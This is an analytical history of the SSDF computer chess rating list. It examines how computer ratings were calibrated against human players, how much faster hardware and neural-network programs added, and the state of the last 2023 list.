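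Christian Donninger, who had written the SSDF's autoplayer, was now the author of Brutus, one of the programs Sonas had rated. In *Does Kasparov play 2800 Elo against a computer?*, Donninger (2003) called this a well-known fault of Elo's model, which underestimates the weaker player when the ratings are far apart. Grandmasters can draw many games in which they stand somewhat worse. Donninger also criticised Sonas for ranking programs on so few games without printing margins of error, which the SSDF did print. Brutus had just moved to second place in Sonas's ranking after 11 games at Lippstadt.

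The cut would probably have been smaller if it had been based on games against stronger grandmasters. The people in Carson's games averaged 2419, over 100 points below the programs' performance, and Sonas counted more than 80% of the opponents in the calibration games as below 2550. Computers fell short of Elo's predictions against these opponents.

The programs could also rank differently against humans than on the SSDF list. In July 2003 Sonas estimated Junior at 2800 and both Shredder and Fritz at 2700 to 2740, although versions of Fritz and Shredder held the top seven places on the SSDF list. Sonas suspected that Junior's lead was exaggerated because its human opponents had been almost 300 points stronger than Shredder's on average.

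### Ratings beyond the human range

Sonas did not think computers would inevitably overtake the best players, but the results changed within about a year. At Bilbao in October 2004, Fritz on a laptop and Hydra, a special-purpose machine, each scored 3.5 out of 4 against leading grandmasters, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines*. In June 2005 Hydra beat Michael Adams, the world number seven, by 5.5 to 0.5. In another match that year, a team of titled players scored 1.5 points out of 16, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

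Such games can show who is stronger, but they are a poor measure of the gap. Hydra's score against Adams implies a lead of 417 points. One more draw for Adams would have reduced this to 280, and one fewer would have made it infinite. From about 2005, useful calibration would have required very long matches that the human was certain to lose. Suitable events were already scarce before then. Crowther noted in 2000 that the Aegon tournament and the Harvard Cup, another contest between people and computers, had disappeared from the calendar, and he doubted that computers belonged in tournaments like Dortmund.

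The wiki page *SSDF* records no change of level after 2000, so later ratings depend on Carson's games and a growing chain of games between programs. The top rating in July 2020 was 3558, about 1,000 points above the performance Koroljow had calculated from Carson's games.

Taken literally, an SSDF rating of 3558 means that Magnus Carlsen, whose peak of 2882 is the highest human rating ever, would score about 2 points in 100 games. If the SSDF list stretches differences above 2600 by a factor of 1.5, as *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)* suggested, the rating corresponds to about 3240 against people, and Carlsen should score 11 points. On either estimate, a 6–0 defeat or a single draw in a six-game match would be unsurprising, so the difference of more than 300 points has almost no practical consequence for a human player.

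The cut matters to anyone who uses the list to date when computers overtook people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) chose 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 and passed Kasparov's record of 2851. Without the 100-point cut of 2000, the top program would have passed 2851 in about the autumn of 2002, when, according to Sonas, a rating first exceeded 2750. The SSDF's rough correction therefore made the date more than three years later. The drawn matches of 2003 and the lopsided ones of 2004 and 2005 are better evidence, and they suggest that the best computers overtook the best human players slightly before 2006.

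When the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a separate testing project, also cut its ratings by 100 points, a participant in the forum thread *CCRL live lists with 100 Elo reduction* suggested giving up any connection with human ratings.

Rating differences still predict how programs will score against each other. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) rates a dedicated machine running Komodo 12.1 at 3177, which is 253 points above an earlier model running Hiarcs 14.1. The Komodo machine should therefore score about 81% against the Hiarcs machine, and this would not change if every rating on the list were raised or lowered by the same amount.

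## Hardware generations from 2000 and what faster computers added

Each rating on the Swedish list is for a program on a particular computer, so the top rating could rise because programs got better or because testers bought faster PCs. After 1999 these two causes are easier to separate, because the SSDF tested nearly all new PC programs on only four standard platforms.

| Platform | Cores | Memory | Years at the top | First year-end leader | Last year-end leader | Gain |
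| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD K6-2, 450 MHz | 1 | 128 MB | 1999–2000 | 2594 | 2607 | 13 |
| AMD Athlon, 1200 MHz | 1 | 256 MB | 2001–07 | 2709 | 2935 | 226 |
| Intel Q6600, 2.4 GHz | 4 | 2 GB | 2008–16 | 3238 | 3366 | 128 |
| AMD Ryzen 7 1800X, 3.6 GHz | 8 | 16 GB | 2017–21 | 3406 | 3578 | 172 |

A program that supports multiple cores can use a chip with four cores, each a complete processor, to search four parts of the tree of moves at once. Versions with this support often have "Deep" in their names, such as Deep Fritz and Deep Rybka. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* reports that the 1800X platform also included a solid-state disk with the Syzygy endgame tables. These tables contain the correct result of every position with six or fewer pieces, so a program that can read them doesn't have to calculate such endings.

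The leader's rating rose by 984 points from the end of 1999 to the end of 2021. Of these, 539 came in years when the hardware platform stayed the same and 445 in the three years when it changed. Hardware can't account for all 445 points, because the leading program also changed in those years.

### Why the platforms lasted so long

The SSDF's testers used their own PCs at home, and an automatic match needed two PCs. When the association moved to the 1800X in 2017, one forum participant said such a PC cost about 1,000 euros without accessories. After every hardware change, some testers also stayed on old machines for a while as others used new ones, as happened in the 1990s with the two speeds of 486.

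It is easy to compare a new version of a program with the previous one when both have played on the same hardware, but otherwise someone has to estimate what the faster hardware added. Thoralf Karlsson did this in ChessBase's *Shredder tops the ratings lists* (2002), when Rebel Century 4.0 had a rating of 2675 on the Athlon and its predecessor had only played on the K6-2. He added 72 points to the old version's rating for the hardware and concluded that the new version was about 85 points better. The testers later finished enough games with Century 4.0 on the K6-2 for a direct comparison. In Sandin and Haworth (2019), *The SSDF rating list, 2019-07*, the new version is only 47 points ahead on the same hardware. The margin of error on that difference is almost 60 points, so Karlsson may still have been right.

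The disadvantage was that the list's test hardware fell behind the PCs people owned. By 2008 the Athlon had been the standard for seven years. ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists* reports that the association switched to the Q6600 and a 64-bit operating system after criticism of its "sub-standard computers".

When Corbit told a chess forum about the 1800X in *In case you missed it*, one reader called the SSDF list "more like a joke" because the SSDF was still testing Stockfish 6 when Stockfish 8 was available. Ed Schröder defended the list for using slow games, opening books and learning, so that every program could compete at its strongest settings.

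### How old and new PCs share one list

The SSDF places a new platform on its rating scale through games against the old one. The first entry on the 1800X was Komodo 11.01, with a rating of 3406. According to the match scores quoted in Corbit's thread, it had scored 72% in 334 games against eight opponents, all on the Q6600. A critic in the thread thought these opponents were too old and weak to determine anything. But after 1,214 games, many of them against other programs on the 1800X, Komodo's rating was 3394, only 12 points lower.

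Some entries played opponents on more than two generations of hardware. ChessBase's *Shredder tops the computer rankings* lists results for Shredder 7.0 on a K6-2 against opponents on the Athlon, the K6-2 and the old 200 MHz Pentium. Older platforms also remained useful for testing weaker new entries. According to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05*, the dedicated machine with Komodo 12.1 that joined the list in 2023 played mostly against programs on the Q6600.

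Matches between platforms were often lopsided, which weakens the comparison between them. Deep Rybka 3 on the Q6600 played 498 of its 1,371 games against programs on the Athlon and scored 90%, a performance of about 3260 using the ratings of July 2019. Against other programs on the Q6600 it scored 67%, a performance of about 3190 using the same ratings. The gap of 70 points is slightly larger than its margin of error of roughly 55. The new platform's position relative to the old one therefore depends somewhat on which games one counts, but it could not be wrong by several hundred points.

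The best links between hardware generations are programs that the SSDF tested on both platforms, because only the computer differs. The SSDF tested more than a dozen such programs for each of the hardware changes of 2001 and 2008, and at least eleven for the 2017 change.

### Gains on unchanged hardware

In the leader series, the top program gained 38 points a year on the Athlon but only 16 a year on the Q6600. From 2008 to 2013 it gained just 3 points in total. Programmers seem to have almost run out of ideas.

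Much of this slowdown comes from how the SSDF tested. Deep Rybka 3 started at 3238 but fell to 3194 by July 2019 as it played more games, so the Q6600 period began from a rating about 44 points too high. The list also lacked some strong programs. The full 2019 list has no entry for Houdini, one of the strongest programs of the early 2010s, and the SSDF had not yet rated Stockfish 8 at the end of 2016. Once rated, Stockfish 8 reached 3413 on the Q6600, 74 points above Komodo 9.1, the official leader of 2016.

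On the 2019 ratings, programs improved by 206 points during the Athlon years, from Chess Tiger 14 to Rybka 2.3.1, or 34 a year. Programs on the Q6600 improved by 219 points from Deep Rybka 3 to Stockfish 8, or about 27 a year. Progress was probably slower in the Q6600 period, but still much faster than the leader series suggests.

Programs could also reach ratings far above 2935 on the Athlon, the figure for the last program to lead the list on that hardware. Testers continued to run some newer programs on it, and Hiarcs 14 reached 3100. That is 384 points more than Chess Tiger 14, the leader in 2001, reached on the same model of single-core PC.

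### The 303 points of 2008

The top rating jumped from 2935 at the end of 2007 to 3238 at the end of 2008. Deep Rybka 3 had replaced Rybka 2.3.1 as the leader, and it ran on four cores instead of one. Its processor had twice the clock speed of the earlier Athlon and did more work in each cycle. The program also had eight times as much memory and ran in 64-bit form, which handles a chessboard conveniently because the board has 64 squares.

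The testers then ran Deep Rybka 3 on the Athlon too, which makes it possible to split the jump in two.

| Entry | First comparison | July 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rybka 2.3.1, Athlon | 2925 | 2922 |
| Deep Rybka 3, Athlon | 3066 | 3071 |
| Deep Rybka 3, Q6600 | 3227 | 3194 |
| Gain from the new program | 141 | 149 |
| Gain from the new PC | 161 | 123 |

At first the faster PC seemed to have contributed slightly more than the program. After more games, the program's contribution was larger, though each gain still has a margin of error of about 40 points. Roughly half of the 303-point jump came from software, so crediting it all to faster hardware would more than double the hardware's effect.

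The SSDF never rated Rybka 2.3.1 on the Q6600, so nobody can repeat the calculation in the other order. The older program might have gained more or less than 123 points from the new PC, which would change the split.

Other programs give a better idea of how much the PC added. Fritz 11 gained 166 points in ChessBase's first comparison and 148 in the 2019 list. The 13 programs on both platforms in 2019 gained an average of 115 points, with a 95% margin of ±11 based on the variation among programs. The gains ranged from 88 for Hiarcs 14 to 148 for Fritz 11, a spread that chance could easily produce.

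The 64-bit code seems to have mattered little by itself. The five programs labelled "x64" on the Q6600 gained 119 points on average, compared with 112 for the other eight. The difference of 7 points has a margin of error of about ±19. The labels may not be completely reliable, because ChessBase's 2008 table marks some programs differently.

The smaller jumps can be split into software and hardware gains in the same way. In 2001 the leader's rating rose by 102 points. On the 2019 list, Chess Tiger 14 is 26 points above Fritz 6, the previous leader, when both run on the K6-2, and it gains another 76 on the Athlon. In 2017 the leader's rating rose by 40 points. Komodo 11.01 was 6 points below Komodo 9.1 on the Q6600, well within the margin of error, and gained 61 on the 1800X, so that year's rise came entirely from hardware.

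The three hardware gains of these leaders, 76, 123 and 61 points, total 260. Faster PCs therefore explain about a quarter of the 984-point rise in the top rating between 1999 and 2021.

### What a doubling of speed was worth

Long before these platforms appeared, Grottling estimated that doubling a computer's speed added 70 to 80 rating points, rather than the 100 estimated from Belle. By 1995 the association's estimate was about 70.

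Belle's figure may have been so high because of self-play. In *Nodes/sec. with last new CPU's!* (2017), Houdini's programmer remarks that self-play tends to inflate rating differences. Sonas's point about the computer that searches slightly deeper applies fully here, because both copies have the same knowledge and the shallower one has no other advantage to compensate.

The 2019 list provides a new test of the Swedish rule for old machines. Seven dedicated computers with 6502 processors appear at two clock speeds each, among them the Novag Constellation at 2 and 3.6 MHz and the Mephisto Polgar at 5 and 10 MHz. Together they gained 557 points over 7.4 doublings of clock speed, or 75 ± 17 points per doubling, which supports Grottling's preferred range.

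For newer platforms, we need to know how much faster each computer was in practice, and clock speed alone is not enough. Grottling told Mally that Fidelity's Mach IV was on average 2.4 times as fast as the Mach III, but that the ratio ranged from 1.8 to 3 depending on the position. The machines ended up 81 rating points apart, which is 64 points per doubling of speed at the average ratio, 96 at the lowest and 51 at the highest.

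The speed gained from a faster computer also depends on the program. In *SCCT Hardware Tournament*, Canbaz measured two PCs with both Rybka 3 and Crafty. The faster PC examined 2.4 times as many positions per second with Rybka and 2.9 times as many with Crafty. The number of rating points gained per doubling of speed therefore depends on which program's speed is measured.

The Athlon's clock speed was 2.7 times the K6-2's. Fritz 0's *Processor benchmarks* (2022), a forum thread, lists one member's approximate chess speeds for related chips. Scaling the figure for a 600 MHz Athlon up to 1200 MHz gives a speed 2.4 times that of a 450 MHz K6-III, a slightly better chip than the K6-2.

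The Q6600 is harder to compare because its four cores search some positions that a single core would have skipped, so they are effectively less than four times as fast as one. Chessqueen (2021) asked a forum how many points an old program gains on a new PC, in *When PC double speed how do we calculate the Elo Gained?*. Larry Kaufman, by then one of the programmers of Komodo, replied that four cores were about as good as one core running three times as fast. The Q6600 also has twice the Athlon's clock speed, so by his estimate it is about six times as fast.

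That is probably too low. One member's result in *Fritz chess benchmark AMD vs Intel vs VIA* corresponds to a score of 13.6 for a 2.4 GHz Q6600, on a scale where a 1 GHz Pentium III scores 1. The speeds in the *Processor benchmarks* thread imply a score of about 1.2 for the Athlon. The Q6600 examined roughly 11 times as many positions per second as the Athlon, a ratio that Kaufman's deduction for four cores reduces to between 8 and 9.

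In the last change, from the Q6600 to the Ryzen 7 1800X, cores times clock speed rose threefold. A reader's comment on ChessBase's *AMD releases new Ryzen processor* (2017) gives a score of 45.99 for the Ryzen 7 1700, apparently on the same Fritz scale, which makes it 3.4 times as fast as the Q6600. The 1800X has the same design as the 1700 but a higher clock speed, nominally 3.6 GHz instead of 3.0, so it should have been about 4 times as fast as the Q6600.

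| Change | Programs | Average gain | Speed ratio | Points per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6502 machines, faster clock | 7 | 80 | 1.3 to 4 | 75 |
| K6-2 to Athlon | 13 | 90 ± 16 | 2.4 to 2.7 | 64 to 72 |
| Athlon to Q6600 | 13 | 115 ± 11 | 6 to 11 | 33 to 44 |
| Q6600 to 1800X | 11 | 50 ± 16 | 3 to 4 | 25 to 31 |

The margins on the average gains add another 12 or 13 points of uncertainty either way to the points per doubling in the second row, 3 or 4 in the third and 8 to 10 in the last. Even so, the gain per doubling of speed fell by about half between the Athlon and the Q6600. It may have fallen again on the 1800X, but the figures are too close and the speed ratios too rough to be sure.

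Kaufman had done a similar calculation from the Swedish list. He found an average gain of 112 points for seven programs from the Athlon to the Q6600, and 51 for fifteen programs from the Q6600 to the 1800X. He had guessed 114 for the first change, made up of 70 for the four cores and 44 for the doubled clock speed, and found the agreement "quite funny". It was partly luck, because each core of the Q6600 was nearly three times as fast as the Athlon, not twice as fast. With that ratio, his rule would have given about 136.

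### The last pairs

The list of December 2023 has five programs on both the Q6600 and the 1800X, including two versions of The Baron.

| Program | Q6600 | 1800X | Gain | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arasan 23.4 | 3444 | 3523 | 79 | ±58 |
| Pedone 3.1 | 3356 | 3430 | 74 | ±54 |
| The Baron 3.43 | 3018 | 3076 | 58 | ±44 |
| Chiron 5.01 | 3315 | 3345 | 30 | ±47 |
| The Baron 3.45 | 3053 | 3081 | 28 | ±74 |

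The gains average 54 points, with a margin of ±25, or 27 to 34 points per doubling, which agrees well with the eleven pairs of 2019. Arasan gained 49 points more than Chiron, but that difference has a margin of about ±75, so it does not show that Arasan made better use of the hardware.

The comparison for The Baron 3.45 is especially loose. In the match scores that Sandin printed, its 1800X and Q6600 entries each played only opponents on the same hardware, so they had no opponent in common. The 28-point difference therefore depends on how other programs' results link the two platforms.

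A few programs also played against themselves on different hardware. In the 2019 match scores, the 1800X beat the Q6600 23.5–16.5 with both Stockfish 9 and Deep Shredder 13, and 22–18 with Komodo 11.01. The total of 69–51 implies a 53-point rating advantage, almost the same as the average from the list. Self-play didn't exaggerate the gain here, although 120 games are far too few to rule out a moderate effect.

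The SSDF said in 1995 that nobody had proved that some programs gained more from speed than others. The strongest evidence that they do comes from the change from K6-2 to Athlon, where the gains of 13 programs ranged from 49 points for Chess Tiger 15 to 135 for Gandalf 4.32h. If all 13 had really gained the same amount, chance would produce so wide a spread only about 1% of the time. Opening books and the choice of opponents could still explain some of the spread.

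In ChessBase's *Fritz still on top of the computer world* (2002), Karlsson pointed out that Fritz 7 was 16 points ahead of Deep Fritz on the Athlon but 21 points behind it on the K6-2. A single reversal like this means little, because a 37-point shift is not unusual given the combined error margins of the four ratings.

### Why the return shrank

Part of the decline in points per doubling comes from counting cores as speed. If the Q6600 was effectively 8.5 times as fast as the Athlon instead of 11, its 115 points amount to 37 per doubling instead of 33, still far below the 64 to 72 of the previous change. The newer PCs also had more memory, and the 1800X had endgame tables. Speed alone would therefore have earned even fewer points, so the real decline is, if anything, larger.

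Diminishing returns from deeper search are a more likely cause. A program that already looks far ahead will usually choose the same move after looking a little further. Kaufman's figures for different time controls fit this, since extra thinking time has much the same effect as a faster processor. He put the gain from a doubling at 63 points in blitz but guessed only about 44 at the SSDF's slow time control. In Canbaz's tournament, Rybka 3's gain per doubling also fell, from 86 points between 95,000 and 230,000 positions per second to 54 between 230,000 and 413,000. But the fastest PC had played only 100 games, and the slowest had two cores instead of four.

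Draws are the other possible explanation. If the faster of two computers wins twice as many games as it loses and 20 games in 100 are drawn, it scores 63%, which is worth 95 rating points. If 60 are drawn, it scores 57%, worth only 47 points, even though its ratio of wins to losses is the same. Strong programs draw more often with each other, and Kaufman suggested this as a reason why the newest ones gained less from extra cores.

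If draws were the main cause, the strongest programs should have gained least from the 1800X. In July 2019 the two versions each of Stockfish and Komodo had gained 35 points on average, and the seven weaker programs 58. This 23-point difference fits the explanation, but its margin of error is more than 30 points. The 2023 pairs don't fit the pattern, because Arasan had by far the highest ratings of the five and also the largest gain. The SSDF's lists don't include the number of draws, which is needed to separate this explanation from diminishing returns.

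After the December 2023 list appeared, a reader asked Sandin whether the SSDF might move to a 12-core Ryzen 7900X, which the reader thought was about four times as fast as the 1800X. If each doubling of speed had added as many points as it did most recently, a fourfold increase would have raised a typical program's rating by 50 to 60 points.

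## Neural-network programs and the last list, 2018 to 2023

Lars Sandin succeeded Karlsson as chairman in 2013. He also ran the rating list and posted each edition on an internet forum, with a report on the newcomers to the list. From February 2019 at the latest, the lists also appeared in the *ICGA Journal*, the successor to the journal that had carried Grottling's articles in the 1980s. Guy Haworth, of Reading in England, co-wrote these reports, beginning with *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-02* (Sandin and Haworth, 2019). The journal version was a table of 50 selected entries. *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) referred readers to the University of Reading's online repository for the full list and the match scores behind it.

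Tony Hedlund, who had kept the SSDF's database of test games since 1997, died in early November 2019. The association dedicated the July 2020 list to him. Sandin's *In memory of Tony Hedlund* describes a member of over 30 years who tested by hand and later by autoplayer, wrote for *PLY* and became a correspondence chess grandmaster. Sandin and Hedlund exchanged mail constantly but never met.

A month after Hedlund's death, SSDF (2019) put the total at 152,211 games. The total then grew by about 3,000 games a year until the end of 2023, down from about 3,800 a year between 2002 and 2019. The loss of Hedlund may explain part of the drop, but it is impossible to say how much without figures for individual testers.

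### Programs that learned to judge positions

Until 2020 the leading programs on the list scored positions by rules that their programmers had largely written by hand. A neural network instead scores them using a large set of numbers, which a training program adjusts over millions of example positions until the scores become good predictions.

Stockfish 12, which led the list at the end of 2020, used a type of neural network called NNUE that runs on an ordinary processor. The network's first layer stores sums based on the pieces and the squares they stand on. Each move affects only a few pieces, so the program adjusts the sums with a few additions and subtractions instead of recalculating them from scratch, and it can still search millions of positions a second.

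Several programs switched to neural networks, and the SSDF tested versions from before and after the change. The Booot ratings below come from *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2022-12-31* (Sandin, 2022), and the others from *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2021-07-28* (Sandin, 2021). Dragon is the neural-network successor to Komodo.

| Versions compared | Platform | Without network | With network | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
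| Komodo 14 and Dragon | 1800X | 3461 | 3557 | 96 |
| Pedone 2.1 and 3 | Q6600 | 3222 | 3317 | 95 |
| Pedone 2.1 and 3 | 1800X | 3305 | 3399 | 94 |
| Booot 6.5 and 7 | 1800X | 3429 | 3471 | 42 |
| Stockfish 11 and 12 | 1800X | 3545 | 3568 | 23 |

The error margins on these gains range from about 47 to 67 points, and the new versions also had other improvements. Still, 95 points is more than a typical program gained from moving from the Q6600 to the 1800X.

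Stockfish's small gain is surprising. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reported a far larger one when the program came out. Even at the top of its margin of error, the gain on the SSDF list was only about 70 points. Developers usually measure such gains in fast games against the previous version, which tends to exaggerate them. Stockfish 11 was also already hard to beat at the SSDF's slow pace, so the network had fewer losses to prevent.

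### Lc0 and the graphics card

Lc0, short for Leela Chess Zero, has a much bigger network and examines far fewer positions. Its network scores each position and estimates which moves are worth trying, and the program spends most of its search on those moves. The network's arithmetic suits a graphics card, which has thousands of small processors working in parallel, much better than it suits an ordinary processor. In July 2021 Lc0 0.26.3 became the first program the SSDF had tested on such a card, an Nvidia RTX 3060 Ti. The program entered the list in first place with a rating of 3581.

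After Sandin (2023) posted *SSDF Rating List 23-05-24*, a reader asked how the two kinds of hardware compared. Sandin checked an endgame in progress between Lc0 and Booot 7.1, in which Lc0 was examining 169,000 positions a second and Booot 14.1 million, or 83 times as many. Both PCs had an 1800X processor, but Lc0 used only two threads, while Booot used all eight cores. Sandin rightly thought the programs worked too differently for speeds or search depths to mean much. Lc0 runs each position through its big network, which takes far more computation than Booot uses on a position and gives the program more information.

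Lc0's use of a graphics card complicates comparisons on a list built on common hardware. When two programs ran on the 1800X, the testers could attribute the difference in rating to the programs and their opening books. But Lc0 had ratings only with the graphics card, so its lead over Stockfish reflects differences in both software and hardware, and the two effects can't be separated using the list.

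The choice of graphics card could easily have decided first place. On the last list, Lc0 led Stockfish by 4 points. If Lc0 gained as much from speed as other programs had on the 1800X, 25 to 31 points per doubling of speed, a card about 10% slower would have eliminated that lead. The 3060 Ti was not an especially fast card, and one reader in 2021 was surprised to see Lc0 on top because the RTX 3080 and 3090 were stronger.

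Lc0's Monte Carlo tree search doesn't explain its rating by itself. The SSDF tested Dragon with this type of search on the 1800X, and on the last list the best such version was 55 points behind the regular Dragon 3.

### The first rating above 3600

In May 2023 Lc0 0.29.0 entered the list at 3610, the first rating above 3600. Sandin reported that it had played 297 games, but the table lists 287, which is also the total of the match scores. The lower end of the rating's margin of error was 3569, below the ratings of two older Lc0 versions and Stockfish 15.

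Lc0's rating was also less reliable because of its opponents. Only 7 of the 287 games were against another program in the top nine. Lc0 had played 80 games against Wasp 5.5, which was rated over 200 points lower, and won 66–14. By December it had played 313 more games, against opponents with an average rating of about 3518, up from 3466. Calculating from the two lists gives a performance rating of roughly 3577 for those games, and Lc0's overall rating fell to 3586.

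All three Lc0 versions lost points after entering the list, but not all for the same reason. Stockfish 11 played no games between July 2021 and December 2023, so its rating could change only when its opponents' ratings changed. The change in its rating is therefore a rough measure of how far ratings at the top of the list drifted.

| Lc0 version | First rating | December 2023 | Change | Stockfish 11 over the same period |
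| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.26.3 | 3581, July 2021 | 3569 | −12 | −16 |
| 0.28.2 | 3591, May 2022 | 3569 | −22 | −8 |
| 0.29.0 | 3610, May 2023 | 3586 | −24 | 0 |

The first version's rating fell only in line with the others. The second and third versions' ratings fell further, as those of new leaders tend to. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) lists the 3591 rating, when Lc0 0.28.2 had played 280 games.

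### The top ten in December 2023

No program was above 3600 on the last list. The first ten places went to versions of just three programs.

| Entry | Rating | 95% range | Games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lc0 0.29.0 | 3586 | 3558–3616 | 600 |
| Stockfish 16 | 3582 | 3534–3632 | 200 |
| Stockfish 15 | 3573 | 3538–3610 | 400 |
| Dragon 3 | 3569 | 3535–3605 | 400 |
| Lc0 0.28.2 | 3569 | 3544–3595 | 780 |
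| Lc0 0.26.3 | 3569 | 3542–3598 | 680 |
| Stockfish 13 | 3569 | 3537–3604 | 480 |
| Dragon 3.3 | 3568 | 3525–3614 | 248 |
| Dragon 2.51 | 3562 | 3526–3601 | 360 |
| Stockfish 14 | 3556 | 3521–3593 | 400 |

Each of these ranges includes all the ratings from 3558 to 3593, so the ten entries could be equally strong. If the ratings are exact, the 30 points between first and tenth place mean that Lc0 would score 54 points in 100 games against Stockfish 14.

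The versions of Stockfish are not in order of release. Stockfish 13 is above Stockfish 14 and only 13 points below Stockfish 16. One reader guessed that the real difference between Stockfish 13 and 15 in long games was perhaps 10 to 15 points. Establishing a difference of 13 points would take about 5,500 games by each version if none were drawn, and about 2,700 if half were. All the SSDF's computers together played 2,872 games in 2023.

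Direct matches between the leaders were almost useless for ranking them. Sandin's reports from 2021 to 2023 give the scores of nine complete 40-game matches between Lc0 and either the regular Dragon or Stockfish (version 12 or later). Lc0 scored 183.5 points out of 360, and no match was more lopsided than 21–19. Without draws, scores of 23–17 either way would have been ordinary, so more than nine games in ten must have been draws, unless wins and losses happened to cancel out almost perfectly in all nine matches. A leader's rating therefore depended mostly on how heavily it beat the weaker programs.

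The year-end leader series has errors for both 2022 and 2023. The leader at the end of 2022 was Lc0 0.28.2 with 3575, but the series lists Lc0 0.26.3 with 3581, the rating from July 2021. For 2023 it lists the right rating, 3586, but again the wrong version, 0.26.3.

### Borrowed opening books

Stockfish does not come with an opening book, so the SSDF used successive editions of "Aggressive", a free book by Fauzi Dabat. Dragon used a book by Erdogan Günes, and Lc0 and Booot used Sedat Canbaz's free "Perfect2021". Arasan, Wasp and Marvin had their own books.

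In 2022 a reader complained that this was "more like book test". The complaint has some merit for comparisons between versions of the same program. Stockfish 13 used edition 4.9 of Dabat's book and Stockfish 16 used edition 5.6, so part of the 13-point difference between them could come from the book. But the nine close matches suggest that none of the leading programs gained much advantage over the others from its book. Lc0 0.28.2 also beat Booot 7 by 48.5–31.5 when both used the same book.

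Ed Schröder returned with a neural-network version of Rebel, written with Chris Whittington, and Jeroen Noomen again supplied the opening book. The SSDF waited to test Rebel until it could use several cores and think during its opponent's turn, like the other programs on the 1800X. Rebel 16.2 was 11th on the last list, with a rating of 3547.

### Machines still played by hand

Some members still tested dedicated chess computers by moving the pieces themselves. The strongest of these computers was the Phoenix Revelation II Anniversary Edition, which runs Komodo 12.1 on two small processor cores of the kind used in phones. Its rating of 3176 was based on 100 games, which took about 400 to 600 hours. It lost 6–14 to Deep Shredder 13 on the Q6600 but beat Deep Junior 12, also on the Q6600, 11.5–8.5.

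The Mephisto Roma II, a machine from 1989 that the SSDF first listed in 2022, was at the bottom of the last table. It had the same program as the Roma of 1987 but ran at 10 MHz instead of 12. Based on the SSDF's results for old machines, the slower speed should have made it about 20 points weaker, but after 100 games it was rated 27 points higher. Sandin trusted the older machine's rating, which was based on 1,519 games played by hand, and predicted that the Roma II's rating would fall. It had lost only 5 points by the end of 2023, when it was rated 1898 after 132 games. The margin of error was about 60 points either way, so the prediction could still have been right.

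### What long games cost

The Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT), a German-run testing project, plays faster games than the SSDF and so can collect many more. It dates from 2005, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. Schüle (2023), in *CEGT*, reported 1,747,367 games at 40 moves in 20 minutes, more than ten times the SSDF's total since 1984. By September 2025, Schüle (2025), in *CEGT*, counted 2,010,745, an increase of about 153,000 games a year, over 50 times the SSDF's output in 2023.

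The longer time control is one reason, and the number of processor cores is another. A 60-move SSDF game could take six hours and occupy two PCs with eight cores each, or 96 core-hours. A CEGT game of the same length between single-core programs takes at most an hour, and needs only one core if neither program thinks during the other's turn. CEGT could play 1,112 such games with Caissa 1.15, which gave it a margin of ±17, compared with about ±49 for Stockfish 16 on the SSDF list.

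Fast games can give results similar to those of the SSDF's slow games. In games of five minutes a side plus three seconds a move, CEGT found The Baron 3.45 to be 33 points better than an earlier version. The SSDF found a gain of 35 points over version 3.43 on the Q6600, but only 5 on the 1800X. Although the SSDF's samples were small, they provided evidence about slow games on several cores, which single-core games cannot provide.

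### An end without an announcement

Sandin posted the list of 31 December 2023 on the forum on 4 January 2024. According to online summaries, the SSDF discontinued the list on 31 December, but Sandin's post contains no farewell. He looked forward to more games between the top programs, said The Baron needed more games on the 1800X, and wished everyone a happy New Year. One reader congratulated him on the list's 40th anniversary, and another asked him to test a newer version of the old ChessMachine.

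Work on the list showed signs of slowing. In May Sandin had planned the next list for August or September, but it came out at the turn of the year, with only 1,549 new games in eight months. None of the 14 dedicated machines in the table had played a game in that time.

The last known list is dated 31 December 2023. No later list or closing statement by the association has been found, and there is no evidence that the SSDF decided to stop on that day.

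In March 2026 the University of Reading's repository still offered the July 2020 report by Sandin and Haworth, with the long list and its match scores. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) directs readers to a second set of files there. Anyone can use the match scores to recalculate the ratings opponent by opponent instead of averaging. Counting the draws would require the games themselves. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Hedlund's database was once free to download, but it is uncertain whether it is still online.

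## The list as a record of forty years of progress

Outsiders usually know the SSDF's work through its year-end leader series, a table of the top entry and its rating each year. The series begins with the Novag Super Constellation at 1631 in 1984 and ends with Lc0 at 3586 in 2023. The top rating rose 1,955 points in 39 years, an average of about 50 a year, but the pace was very uneven.

| Period | Rating at start | Rating at end | Points per year |
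| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1984–1993 | 1631 | 2235 | 67 |
| 1993–2003 | 2235 | 2791 | 56 |
| 2003–2013 | 2791 | 3241 | 45 |
| 2013–2023 | 3241 | 3586 | 35 |

On these figures, the best programs improved about half as fast in the last decade as in the first. This comparison depends partly on 1631 and 3586 being on the same scale. The SSDF lowered its whole list by about 180 points in the 1980s and by another 100 in August 2000, so ratings copied from the original lists would not be comparable.

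### Recalculated and first-printed ratings

The series lists MChess Pro 5.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium as the leader of 1995, with a rating of 2306. But in its questions and answers of that year, SSDF rated Genius 3.0 at 2440 on the same kind of PC. The 134-point difference can't reflect a real decline in the best program's strength within a few months.

Hjorth's program recalculated every rating for each new list, so we can look up the 1995 entries in the full July 2019 list that Sandin and Haworth published.

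| Entry | 1995 | July 2019 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psion on an Atari | 1882 | 1787 | −95 |
| Fidelity Mach III | 1994 | 1897 | −97 |
| Mephisto Polgar, 5 MHz | 1973 | 1875 | −98 |
| Fidelity Elite 68030 | 2122 | 2024 | −98 |
| Hiarcs 2, 486 at 33 MHz | 2208 | 2106 | −102 |
| Mephisto Gideon, 486 | 2280 | 2173 | −107 |
| Hiarcs 3, Pentium | 2391 | 2275 | −116 |
| Genius 3, Pentium | 2440 | 2313 | −127 |

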